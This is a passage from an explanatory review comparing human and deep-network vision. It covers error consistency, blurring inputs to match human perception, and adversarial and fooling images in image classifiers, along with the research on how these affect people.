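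Two observers who use the same method should make similar mistakes, but a high $\kappa$ does not prove that their methods are the same. Different methods can lead to similar mistakes, just as two sorting programs can produce the same ordered list by different steps. Unequal accuracy also limits $\kappa$, so a network can look less human just by making fewer mistakes. If a person scores 80% and a network 95%, $\kappa$ cannot exceed about 0.35, even if the person also misnames every picture that the network gets wrong.

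Geirhos and colleagues first applied error consistency to the pictures in which shape and texture conflict. It was 0.331 between people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. AlexNet, from 2012, was slightly more consistent with people, at 0.080. Sixteen CNNs of varying accuracy gave similar results, and their consistency with people was also close to zero on line drawings. The more accurate networks made errors more like people's only on silhouettes.

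The networks agreed with one another far more than they agreed with people, and more than people agreed with one another. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections inspired by the brain, was then a leading model for predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys. Its consistency was 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50, so a network can evidently predict neural activity well without making the same errors as people.

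### Which gap closed by 2021

The 2018 experiments could not show whether people and networks failed on the same pictures, because different people had seen different ones. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark in which several people saw the same pictures. It contains 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of pictures. Twelve sets are degraded photographs adapted from the 2018 study. The other five are sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, photographs restyled as paintings, and the shape-texture conflicts.

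The researchers tested 52 models on it, 24 of which were ordinary CNNs trained on ImageNet. The rest differed in training method, architecture or amount of training data, which ranged from about one million to about one billion pictures.

The gap in accuracy was closing. The largest vision transformer, trained on 14 million pictures, surpassed people's average accuracy, and Noisy Student, a more conventional network trained on 300 million, surpassed it by a large margin. The amount of data had the biggest effect, though architecture helped somewhat. Training without labels made little difference. Networks trained on adversarial examples did worse on ordinary degradation, and a 90-degree rotation cut their accuracy by 50%. People again had only 200 milliseconds per picture and might do better with more time, so the comparison favours machines in one respect.

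The gap in error consistency remained. Wichmann and Geirhos read the results as showing that even the best models agreed with people only about half as well as people agreed with one another. But the average over 17 sets hides two patterns. On sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, shape-texture conflicts and blurred photographs, people were still more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy predicted its consistency almost perfectly. On the other twelve sets, the models were more accurate than people, and further gains in accuracy did not increase consistency. Unequal accuracy lowers the maximum possible $\kappa$, which may explain part of this second pattern.

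Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks of different designs make similar mistakes because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. If so, two copies of one architecture trained on very different pictures should agree less than two different architectures trained on the same pictures. They found evidence for this when they compared networks trained on ordinary and on repainted photographs. Training data therefore seem to affect which pictures a network gets wrong more than its architecture does. Shared mistakes also make it less useful to combine several networks, since combining them helps most when they make different mistakes.

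CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, stood out by coming close to people on several measures, including error consistency. The amount of data alone probably does not explain this, because Noisy Student had a comparable amount and was accurate but inconsistent with people. To test whether CLIP had benefited from better labels, the researchers had it relabel ImageNet and trained ResNet-50 on the new labels, but that network became no more robust. Training ResNet-50 by CLIP's method also gave poor results, so the advantage apparently depended on combining that method with a transformer.

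### Blurring the pictures only for the network

Two years later, Jaini and colleagues adapted Imagen, which generates pictures from text, to classify pictures. Its classifications were more consistent with people's than those of any earlier model. They speculated that this came from learning to generate pictures, or from the noise added to pictures during training. The claim seemed to support neuroscience theories in which human vision works by generating expectations of what is there.

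In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noticed that Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels before processing it, while the usual size on this benchmark is 224 × 224. Shrinking removes fine detail, much as blurring does. They therefore blurred the input to a large CLIP model, which does not generate pictures, without retraining it. The human data still came from people who had seen the pictures without this added blur.

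| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| CLIP model, no added blur | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| CLIP model, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| CLIP model, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| CLIP model, filter fitted to people's answers | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Shrinking the pictures was enough to move the CLIP model past Imagen, and blurring them worked slightly better. Most of the other models that Wolff and colleagues tried also improved, though too much blur eventually lowered the consistency again. The last row of the table shows a filter that they optimised for agreement with people, which was also mostly a low-pass filter. Because they fitted and tested it on the same pictures, 0.38 may be a little too high.

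These results remove the main reason for crediting Imagen's human-like behaviour to its generative training, because CLIP, which lacks that training, can do better when its input is equally coarse. Generative training may still contribute, since the experiment changed CLIP's input but did not give Imagen sharper pictures. Crediting the behaviour to generative training would now require a comparison at equal resolution.

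The blur may have raised $\kappa$ partly by lowering the model's accuracy to the human level. Matched accuracy raises the maximum possible $\kappa$, and Wolff and colleagues found that these CLIP-type models tended to be most consistent with people when their accuracy was about the same. But matched accuracy does not seem to be the full explanation, because Imagen's accuracy was already within one percentage point of people's, yet its consistency was only 0.31. What is removed from the picture also seems to matter.

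Their explanation is that blur gives the network roughly the information that people had. The eye's optics and the first stages of visual processing weaken fine detail, especially during a brief glimpse. Vision scientists describe this with the contrast sensitivity function, which gives the contrast a person needs to detect stripes of a given width shown for a given time. When Wolff and colleagues used the known function for 200 milliseconds as the filter, error consistency reached 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur. In Firestone's terms, they had given the machine a human limitation, and much of the difference disappeared. The result applies only to glimpses, because people who look longer can use more detail and make too few mistakes for a useful comparison.

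Earlier researchers had blurred the training pictures instead. One such attempt improved error consistency only slightly, to values below 0.2, perhaps because a network trained on blurred pictures learns to overcome the blur. Its mistakes would then no longer resemble those of people, who cannot change the optics of their eyes through training.

People differ from one another, so no model can agree perfectly with all of them. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency on the benchmark is 0.674, which would require an accuracy of 67%. As accuracy approaches 100%, the highest possible error consistency falls to zero, so a model cannot maximise both. In this experiment, the more human-like model was six percentage points less accurate.

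### Grading distortions by how hard people find them

An average over a whole benchmark mixes pictures that people find easy with some that leave them guessing. The settings of the distortions are no help in separating these, because nothing links a certain width of blur to a certain amount of noise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, instead graded each setting by its effect on people, using answers from the 2021 benchmark. Their score is

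$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

Here $l$ is a person's accuracy $p$ converted to the logit scale, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The numerator is the average $l$ for distorted pictures minus the average for undistorted ones, and $s_{ud}$ is the spread among people on undistorted pictures. If accuracy is typically 95% without distortion and 70% with it, the logits are about 2.94 and 0.85. With a spread of 0.5, the score is about −4.2, meaning the distortion lowers performance by about four times the normal variation among people.

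The settings fell into four groups by score. In the first, people did about as well as on normal photographs. The second, which Xu and colleagues call near, contains moderate difficulties, and the third, called far, contains severe ones. In the fourth, people were guessing, so the researchers left it out of the comparison between model families. The pattern of people's mistakes supported this grouping, because it depended more on how hard a distortion was than on its type, such as noise or blur.

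Because $\kappa$ ignores which wrong answer an observer gives, Xu and colleagues added misclassification agreement, a measure of how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong label. They averaged the two measures for each model and divided the result by the corresponding figure for pairs of people. A model with a ratio of 1 would agree with people as much as people agree with one another.

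How the models ranked in similarity to people depended on the difficulty of the images. In the near group, VLMs and CNNs failed more like people than ViTs did. In the far group, VLMs and ViTs were about equally human-like, and both were more so than CNNs. Under strong blur and strong uniform noise, the CNNs' error consistency with people dropped almost to zero. In both groups, the models agreed with people far less than people agreed with each other.

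The good result for CNNs on mild distortions is surprising, given their reputation for relying on texture. One explanation, from Xu and colleagues, is that fur and outline still indicate the same object in a mildly degraded photograph. Another is that people also use some texture when the picture is slightly unclear. A CNN that makes human-like mistakes in light noise may still behave quite differently in heavy noise, which a test under mild conditions would not reveal.

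Whether architecture causes these differences is less clear. The families also differed in their training, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and VLMs learn from captions as well as pictures. Their ViT group also includes EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network rather than a transformer. The human data come from only four people per setting. The warning about averages seems more reliable than the exact ranking, and it applies to the 2021 results too.

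### Whether better networks are worse models of primate vision

For some years, networks that were better at naming objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in the visual system of monkeys. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue that this trend has reversed. They present three tests:

1. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark, networks predicted neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects, better and better until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. They then explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks have since done worse.
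2. The second test used recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural images. Among hundreds of networks, 111 named objects about as accurately as people and four did so more accurately. But EVA-02, one of those four, released in 2023, predicted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.
3. In an online game, people marked the parts of a picture that helped most in recognising the object. The researchers compared these marks with maps of the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. The best match, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, captured about half of the variation in people's maps, and the match dropped steeply for networks with higher accuracy.

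Linsley and colleagues conclude that the most accurate networks now rely on cues that primates use little or not at all, such as backgrounds and watermarks. They want vision scientists to train their own models of the brain, on data closer to what a growing animal sees, instead of waiting for the AI industry to produce good ones.

Wichmann and Geirhos are more hopeful. They call networks "promising—but not yet adequate" as models of how people recognise objects at a glance. They say an adequate model must both predict and help explain people's answers to individual pictures. Networks fall short on prediction because of the gap in error consistency, and on explanation because nobody can yet say in useful detail how a large network reaches its decisions. But they point to the rapid progress in robustness between 2018 and 2021 and to newer models that rely more on shape, and they stress that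 any verdict applies only to the networks of its time.

The two papers agree that high accuracy does not make a network human-like, but they disagree on whether further progress in AI is likely to help. Their evidence is hard to compare. The first two tests by Linsley and colleagues concern neurons, and CORnet-S showed that a network can predict neurons' responses well and still fail on different pictures from people. The third test is closer to behaviour, but it relies on maps of influential pixels, and Wichmann and Geirhos doubt that such maps explain what a network has learned. None of the three tests directly measures whether networks and people make the same mistakes. The 2021 benchmark did measure this, and found that agreement on mistakes rose with accuracy on five sets of pictures but not on twelve others, so it supports neither a general rise nor a general decline.

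In the blurring experiment, a very accurate model became much more human-like without retraining, so it must already have learned cues that work roughly as people's do. But it lost its lead in accuracy, which suggests that the lead came from fine detail that people could not use in a glimpse. This fits Linsley and colleagues' suspicion about where the extra accuracy comes from.

### Training networks on human judgements

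Developers can also train networks directly to agree with people. Linsley and colleagues describe harmonization, which trains a network both to name objects and to base its decisions on the parts of the picture that people marked in the online game. Harmonized networks predicted the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex significantly better, and their responses to adversarial changes were more like people's. The architecture therefore doesn't make the decline in the three tests inevitable. But harmonization needs human markings for a large number of pictures, and ordinary training on pictures from the internet doesn't supply them.

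In 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues used judgements of similarity instead. They first trained a teacher model to imitate people's choices about which pictures belong together, then used it to adjust existing vision models, so people did not have to judge every training picture. The adjusted models matched human similarity judgements more closely, on both fine distinctions and broad ones, such as animals versus vehicles. They also performed better on pictures unlike those they were trained on. Agreement with people and performance improved together, whereas blurring had improved one and worsened the other. But the two experiments measured different kinds of agreement. A model may learn that a cat is more like a dog than like a truck and still misidentify different noisy photographs of cats from the ones people misidentify.

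## Changes too small for people to notice

People can see noise and blur, but an adversarial example looks untouched to them. Its small, calculated changes can still make a network change its answer. This is a clear case of over-sensitivity, but researchers dispute the cause. The network may have a defect, or it may be responding to something real in photographs that people cannot see. Experiments since 2018 suggest that such changes also affect people to some degree.

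### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, expected a good network to ignore tiny changes, because tiny changes do not turn one object into another. They tested this by choosing a wrong label and searching for the smallest change that would make a network give that label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $r$ is the change and $l$ is the wrong label. The length $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

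The search succeeded for every picture and network tested. AlexNet, for example, recognised a set of photographs correctly but labelled the altered versions "ostrich", although each looked like the original. The average change to a pixel value was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Random changes reduce a network's accuracy far less than calculated ones. On handwritten digits, calculated changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of the answers were still right.

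Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks other than the one they were made to fool. One small network misread 20.3% of the digits that Szegedy and colleagues had altered to fool a larger one, but it misread none when they instead added random noise about 50% stronger than the alterations. Even networks trained on separate halves of the data shared some of these errors, which is hard to explain if adversarial examples exploit accidental flaws in one network's parameters.

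### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that deep networks are vulnerable to these small changes because they behave too much like simple linear models. Earlier explanations had blamed the complicated, nonlinear way the networks combine their inputs.

A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose nobody may change any value by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. To raise the score as much as possible, an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every value that has a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. All the small effects then point the same way. With $n$ pixel values and weights of average size $m$, the score rises by

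$$\varepsilon m n$$

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in total. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.1, and each value moves by 0.01 in a direction chosen to push the score the same way. Each value contributes only about 0.001 on average, but together they shift the score by about 150. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel out, and with weights that all have a size of 0.1, the typical shift would be about 0.4. The calculated change is nearly 400 times as effective, although it moves each value by the same amount.

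Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated a network as linear in the neighbourhood of a given picture and took one step:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the change to the picture, $\theta$ the network's parameters, $y$ the right label and $J$ the loss. For each pixel value, the gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction of change that would increase the loss and how steeply the loss would rise. The sign function keeps only the direction. Training uses much the same calculation to adjust the parameters and reduce the loss, whereas this step adjusts the picture to increase it.

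The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a photo of a panda that GoogLeNet labeled a "gibbon" after each pixel value changed by 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store. A larger change of 0.25 left handwritten digits easy to read, but one network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Simple models can have this weakness too. A linear model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% wrong after such a change.

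The linear account explains how many tiny changes can have a large combined effect, and why an attack can work on several networks if they have learned similar weights. But it doesn't explain why separately trained networks would all use patterns that people can barely see.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the patterns really do predict the right answer. They defined this for a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

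$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho, \quad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma, \quad \gamma > 0$$

A feature that passes only the first test is useful but non-robust. For example, suppose the average agreement is 0.3, and a tiny change can always lower it by 0.5. An attacker can then bring it down to −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, because nobody attacks the training pictures.

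To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on nothing else:

1. They took a picture, say of a dog, and chose another class, say cat.
2. They altered the picture very slightly, until a standard network classified it as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered picture "cat", although to a person it still showed a dog.
4. They did this for the whole training set and trained a new network on the result.
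5. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose the new class at random for each picture, so what people could see in it gave almost no information about the label. In another, they used a fixed rule, which might relabel all dogs as "cats". A network that learned from what people could see in those pictures would then call every ordinary dog in the test a cat.

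The table shows accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and about 11% on restricted ImageNet, which groups photographs into nine broad classes.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
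| Altered pictures, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person who studied the fixed-rule pictures would learn the wrong names for everything, but the network learned to name many real dogs and cats correctly. It could only have learned this from the tiny changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of the new class. On this account, an attacker who makes a network label a picture "cat" adds faint patterns that do help identify real cats.

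In one experiment, researchers built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network that was fairly accurate and had some resistance to attack. A set built in the same way from a standard network's features produced an accurate network with almost no resistance. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as on the training method.

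Their explanation also covers attacks that work on several networks. They trained networks of five designs on the fixed-rule pictures, which they had altered to fool a ResNet-50. Adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures, presumably because those designs use features similar to ResNet-50's.

### Why a good learner would use a faint pattern

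Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a mathematical model in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of data points. In an invented example of such a model, feature A averages +0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Feature B averages +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1, and varies independently of A. A person would notice only B, because the values of A are so small. Yet A alone gives the right class 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for B alone and 98.7% for the two together.

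The best classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives A a weight of 400 and B a weight of 1. A typical member of the positive class has A = 0.01 and B = 1, so it scores 400 × 0.01 + 1 × 1 = 5. Lowering A by 0.02 reduces the score by 8, to −3, and changes the classification to negative. The classifier is still the best one for its task, because its weights depend on how reliably each feature separates the classes, while people judge the size of a change by how much of it they can see. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, meaning that a change counts as "small" only under a measure that people have chosen.

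### Objections to "features, not bugs"

The experiment does not show that every adversarial example works this way. Nakkiran constructed examples that failed to transfer to other networks, and a new network could not learn to classify well from them. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never ruled out other causes, and that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that rely on such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

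Goh, another critic, pointed out that the calculated changes could carry weak traces of robust features. In the random version, a network might learn from these traces instead of from invisible patterns, and he found that they could account for a small amount of the accuracy. The objection is weaker against the fixed-rule version, where the robust features mostly point to the wrong class and should lower the test score. The 43.7% accuracy in that version is therefore more persuasive than the 63.3% in the random version.

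*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these patterns are. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. Judging by its title, the paper argues that they fall short. A pattern could help a network match pictures to labels without containing much other information about the object.

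The patterns may also be closer to what people see than the word "invisible" suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things that people do see, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. If so, an attacker could exploit the network's response to whiskers without drawing anything a person would recognise as whiskers. This would fit the earlier finding that networks rely heavily on local details. It would also mean that networks differ from people partly in how much weight they give to small details.

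These objections narrow the conclusion but do not refute the main result. A network trained on images whose labels look wrong to people can still classify ordinary photographs far better than chance, which simple malfunction cannot explain.

### What the changes do to people at a glance

If the patterns are real regularities in photographs, human vision might respond to them too, at least weakly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this with 38 people. They calculated each change to fool ten CNNs at once, because a change that works on many networks seemed more likely to work on people too. They also gave the CNNs an extra first layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture, much as the eye does.

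People saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and then chose between two answers (cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage). The changes were as large as 32 of the 255 brightness steps. People could notice the changes, but with enough time they would generally still name the original object.

Any disturbance might make a picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers also tested the same change flipped upside down. With the calculated change, 22 of 35 people were less accurate than with the flipped one for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. A later paper, which seems to analyse the same data, reports an average increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points.

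In another condition, both of the answers people could choose were wrong. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the change only damaged the picture, people should have chosen each answer half the time. Instead, in all three groups of pictures, they were significantly more likely to choose the answer that the change favoured.

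### What "above chance" means

The later paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they wanted. In one experiment, the original might be an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people were asked which looked more like a cat. In other trials, they were asked which looked more like a truck. About 390 people took part, and the largest change to any pixel value was 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps.

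Even when no value had moved by more than two steps, people chose the version that the network favoured in 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A network that had played no part in calculating the changes chose it in 85.3% of trials. Across all four sizes of change, people's preference was about 5 to 7 percentage points above chance.

To see how small an effect 52% is, imagine that the change decides the answer in 4 trials out of 100 and a coin decides the other 96. The coin gives the favoured answer 48 times, which makes 52 in total. For the network's 85.3%, the change would have to decide about 71 trials. With hundreds of people and many trials each, a preference of 52% can be statistically reliable without being large. (Inattentive participants also pull the human figure towards 50%, so the true effect may be somewhat bigger.)

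The result also does not show what people would call the picture if simply asked to name it. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, and that people still clearly see the original object. In a separate test with single pictures, people made relatively few naming errors even at 16 steps. By the earlier definition, $h(x')$ still equals $h(x)$, and the network is still over-sensitive.

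Veerabadran and colleagues ran two other experiments to guard against simpler explanations. In one, both pictures showed a cat, one altered to be more cat-like and the other less. The question made sense, but sharpening or blurring might have explained the answers. In the other, one picture carried the change and the other carried a mirror image of it, so both were altered equally, but one could still look more distorted. Asking opposite questions about the same pair avoids both problems, because a general preference for the sharper or more distorted picture would not reverse with the question. However, it requires people to judge which omelette is more like a cat, and nobody knows exactly how they interpret that question. All three experiments gave similar results, which makes a shared flaw less likely.

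In a direct comparison, people also tended to choose changes calculated with a transformer over those from a CNN. The transformer's changes followed the edges of objects more closely, and its shape bias was slightly higher (46.9% compared with 41.7%). Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistics of natural images. This supports the idea that the patterns are real, but people give them so little weight that they rarely affect an ordinary judgement.

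### Adversarial training and its price

The most direct defence is to include attacked pictures, with their correct labels, in the training. For each training picture, the procedure searches for the small change that does most harm, and then adjusts the parameters so that the network gets the altered picture right:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

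The loss is $L$, the inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. The condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon$ means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Because the network changes during training, the procedure has to keep calculating new attacks.

Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it on images altered with their one-step method. Its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. The linear account predicts this, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel, so the training images seldom include a harmful change.

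Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures because it discourages features that are predictive but easy to disturb. In the invented example with features A and B, a classifier that ignores the faint feature A is much harder to fool, but its accuracy falls from 98.7% to 84.1%. Ilyas and colleagues stress that this trade-off is not inevitable. They describe similar data on which a classifier could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training would not find that classifier.

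Modern methods also need about nine times the usual computation for each round of training, because they usually take ten small steps to attack each picture. The protection applies to the kind of change used in training. As earlier sections reported, networks trained this way can do worse on ordinary degradation and may miss changes that alter the right answer.

### Robust networks can find changes that people see

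Changes calculated to fool an adversarially trained network can also change what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used an ordinary ResNet-50 and adversarially trained versions of it to calculate changes to pictures. They showed people each altered picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

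The ordinary network's changes had very little effect on people. With the most effective robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category at the largest change tested. When the researchers chose a new category in advance, people gave that answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Showing the pictures for between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so brief viewing does not explain why people's answers changed.

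These changes were small by one measure but not invisible. Gaziv and colleagues limited the length $\|\delta\|_2$ to 30, which is well below the usual distance between two natural photographs. But changing every value in a picture this size by two brightness steps gives a length of about 3, and changing every value by 16 steps gives about 24. The largest changes were therefore slightly bigger than the largest ones in the side-by-side experiments and about ten times as big as the smallest. Changes made using the ordinary network had the same limit but barely affected people, so the effect depends on the pattern of a change as well as its size.

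This suggests that adversarial training moves a network towards features that people also use. To make such a network label an image as a bird, an attacker has to draw something rather like a bird, which people then see. The match is incomplete, since the change had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as the robust network. It is also debatable whether people have been "fooled", because calling a picture of a dog a bird may be reasonable if it now contains a recognisable bird.

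### How far robustness has come

The same ambiguity affects the tests researchers use to measure progress. The standard test uses the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and lets an attack change each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Researchers run a fixed set of strong attacks, called AutoAttack, against the network. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly both before and after every attack. The true figure may be lower, because someone could still invent a better attack.

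*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported a network that got 73.71% of attacked pictures right. This was a record, up from 71.07%, even though the pictures came from one of the easiest collections. The network was trained on 500 million pictures, most of them artificial. It got 93.68% of unattacked pictures right, whereas the best networks without protection against attacks get almost all of them right.

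More computing power alone is unlikely to solve this. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which were much smaller, so the exact number of years is unreliable.

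They then looked at why the curve levels off below 100%. Of the 10,000 attacked test pictures, 2,629 had fooled the record network. Three people classified those 2,629 and got only about 64% right. Assuming people would name all the other attacked pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, and the rest showed no clear object. If an attack turns a horse into a convincing deer, the answer "deer" should not count as an error by the network. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

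This leaves a gap of about 17 percentage points, so ambiguous pictures explain only part of the network's failures. The human figures are rough because they come from just three people, all members of the research team. The comparison also favours people in one respect, because the attacks targeted the network's weaknesses and nobody can calculate a similar attack on a human brain.

The gap had not closed by March 2026, according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They write that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision after more than a decade of work, and they offer a geometric explanation. For each class, they consider all the inputs to which a network gives that label with more than 90% confidence, and estimate in how many independent directions these inputs vary. One of their measures is

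$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation in direction $j$. If the inputs vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. Real photographs of one class had a dimension $d$ of about 10, while the inputs that a standard network confidently put in that class had a $d$ of about 3,060. The network's "cat" region therefore extends in almost every direction and includes inputs that look like noise to people. It also comes close to any picture, so a small change to a picture of a dog is enough to move it into the region. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, but even the best had a $d$ of about 250.

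The correlation fits the explanation but does not prove it, since adversarial training could shrink these regions and improve robustness through separate mechanisms. The figure of 10 is probably too low for people, because it comes only from photographs, and people also recognise cats in drawings, cartoons and noisy pictures. Correcting for this would probably narrow the gap with 250, but is unlikely to account for a standard network's 3,060.

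## Images and sounds that only the model recognises

A standard network classifies some images that look like noise to people as "cat". An attacker can therefore search for a meaningless picture that the network confidently labels "cat", without starting from a photograph. This is a case of under-sensitivity, because the network gives the same label to two pictures that people see have nothing in common.

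### Confident labels for static and patterns

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to find pictures that networks recognise but people don't. A program made random changes to a picture and passed the result to a network. If the network's confidence in some label was higher than for any earlier picture, the program kept the new picture as the best for that label and used it to produce later ones. The program selected pictures by the network's confidence alone, and nobody checked whether they looked like anything.

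The program drew pictures in two ways. In one, it changed pixels independently, which produced something like television static. In the other, it changed a formula that calculates each pixel's colour from its position, which produced patterns with symmetry and repetition.

Within 50 generations, the search produced static that a small network trained on handwritten digits labelled as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 labels was only 21.59%, though it reached at least 99% for 45 of them. Using patterns instead of static raised the median to 88.11% in 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence on natural photographs.

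The patterns often contain a recognisable piece of the object. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. The search only has to find something that separates one label from the other 999, which doesn't require the rest of the object. Many patterns repeat the same piece many times, and removing some of the copies often lowered AlexNet's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that networks learn small and medium-sized details more than overall structure, which fits the later experiments on rearranged shapes.

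Such high confidence is less strange given how a classifier calculates it. The network computes a score $s_k$ for each label $k$ and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a pattern gives "baseball" a score of 12 and each of the other 999 labels a score of 0. The confidence in "baseball" is then $e^{12}/(e^{12} + 999)$, or 99.4%. This number compares the labels with one another and does not measure whether the picture resembles anything in the training set. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a generative model might be harder to fool because it also estimates how probable the picture itself is, and could discount its answer for an improbable one. They could not test this because the generative models of the time did not work well on large photographs.

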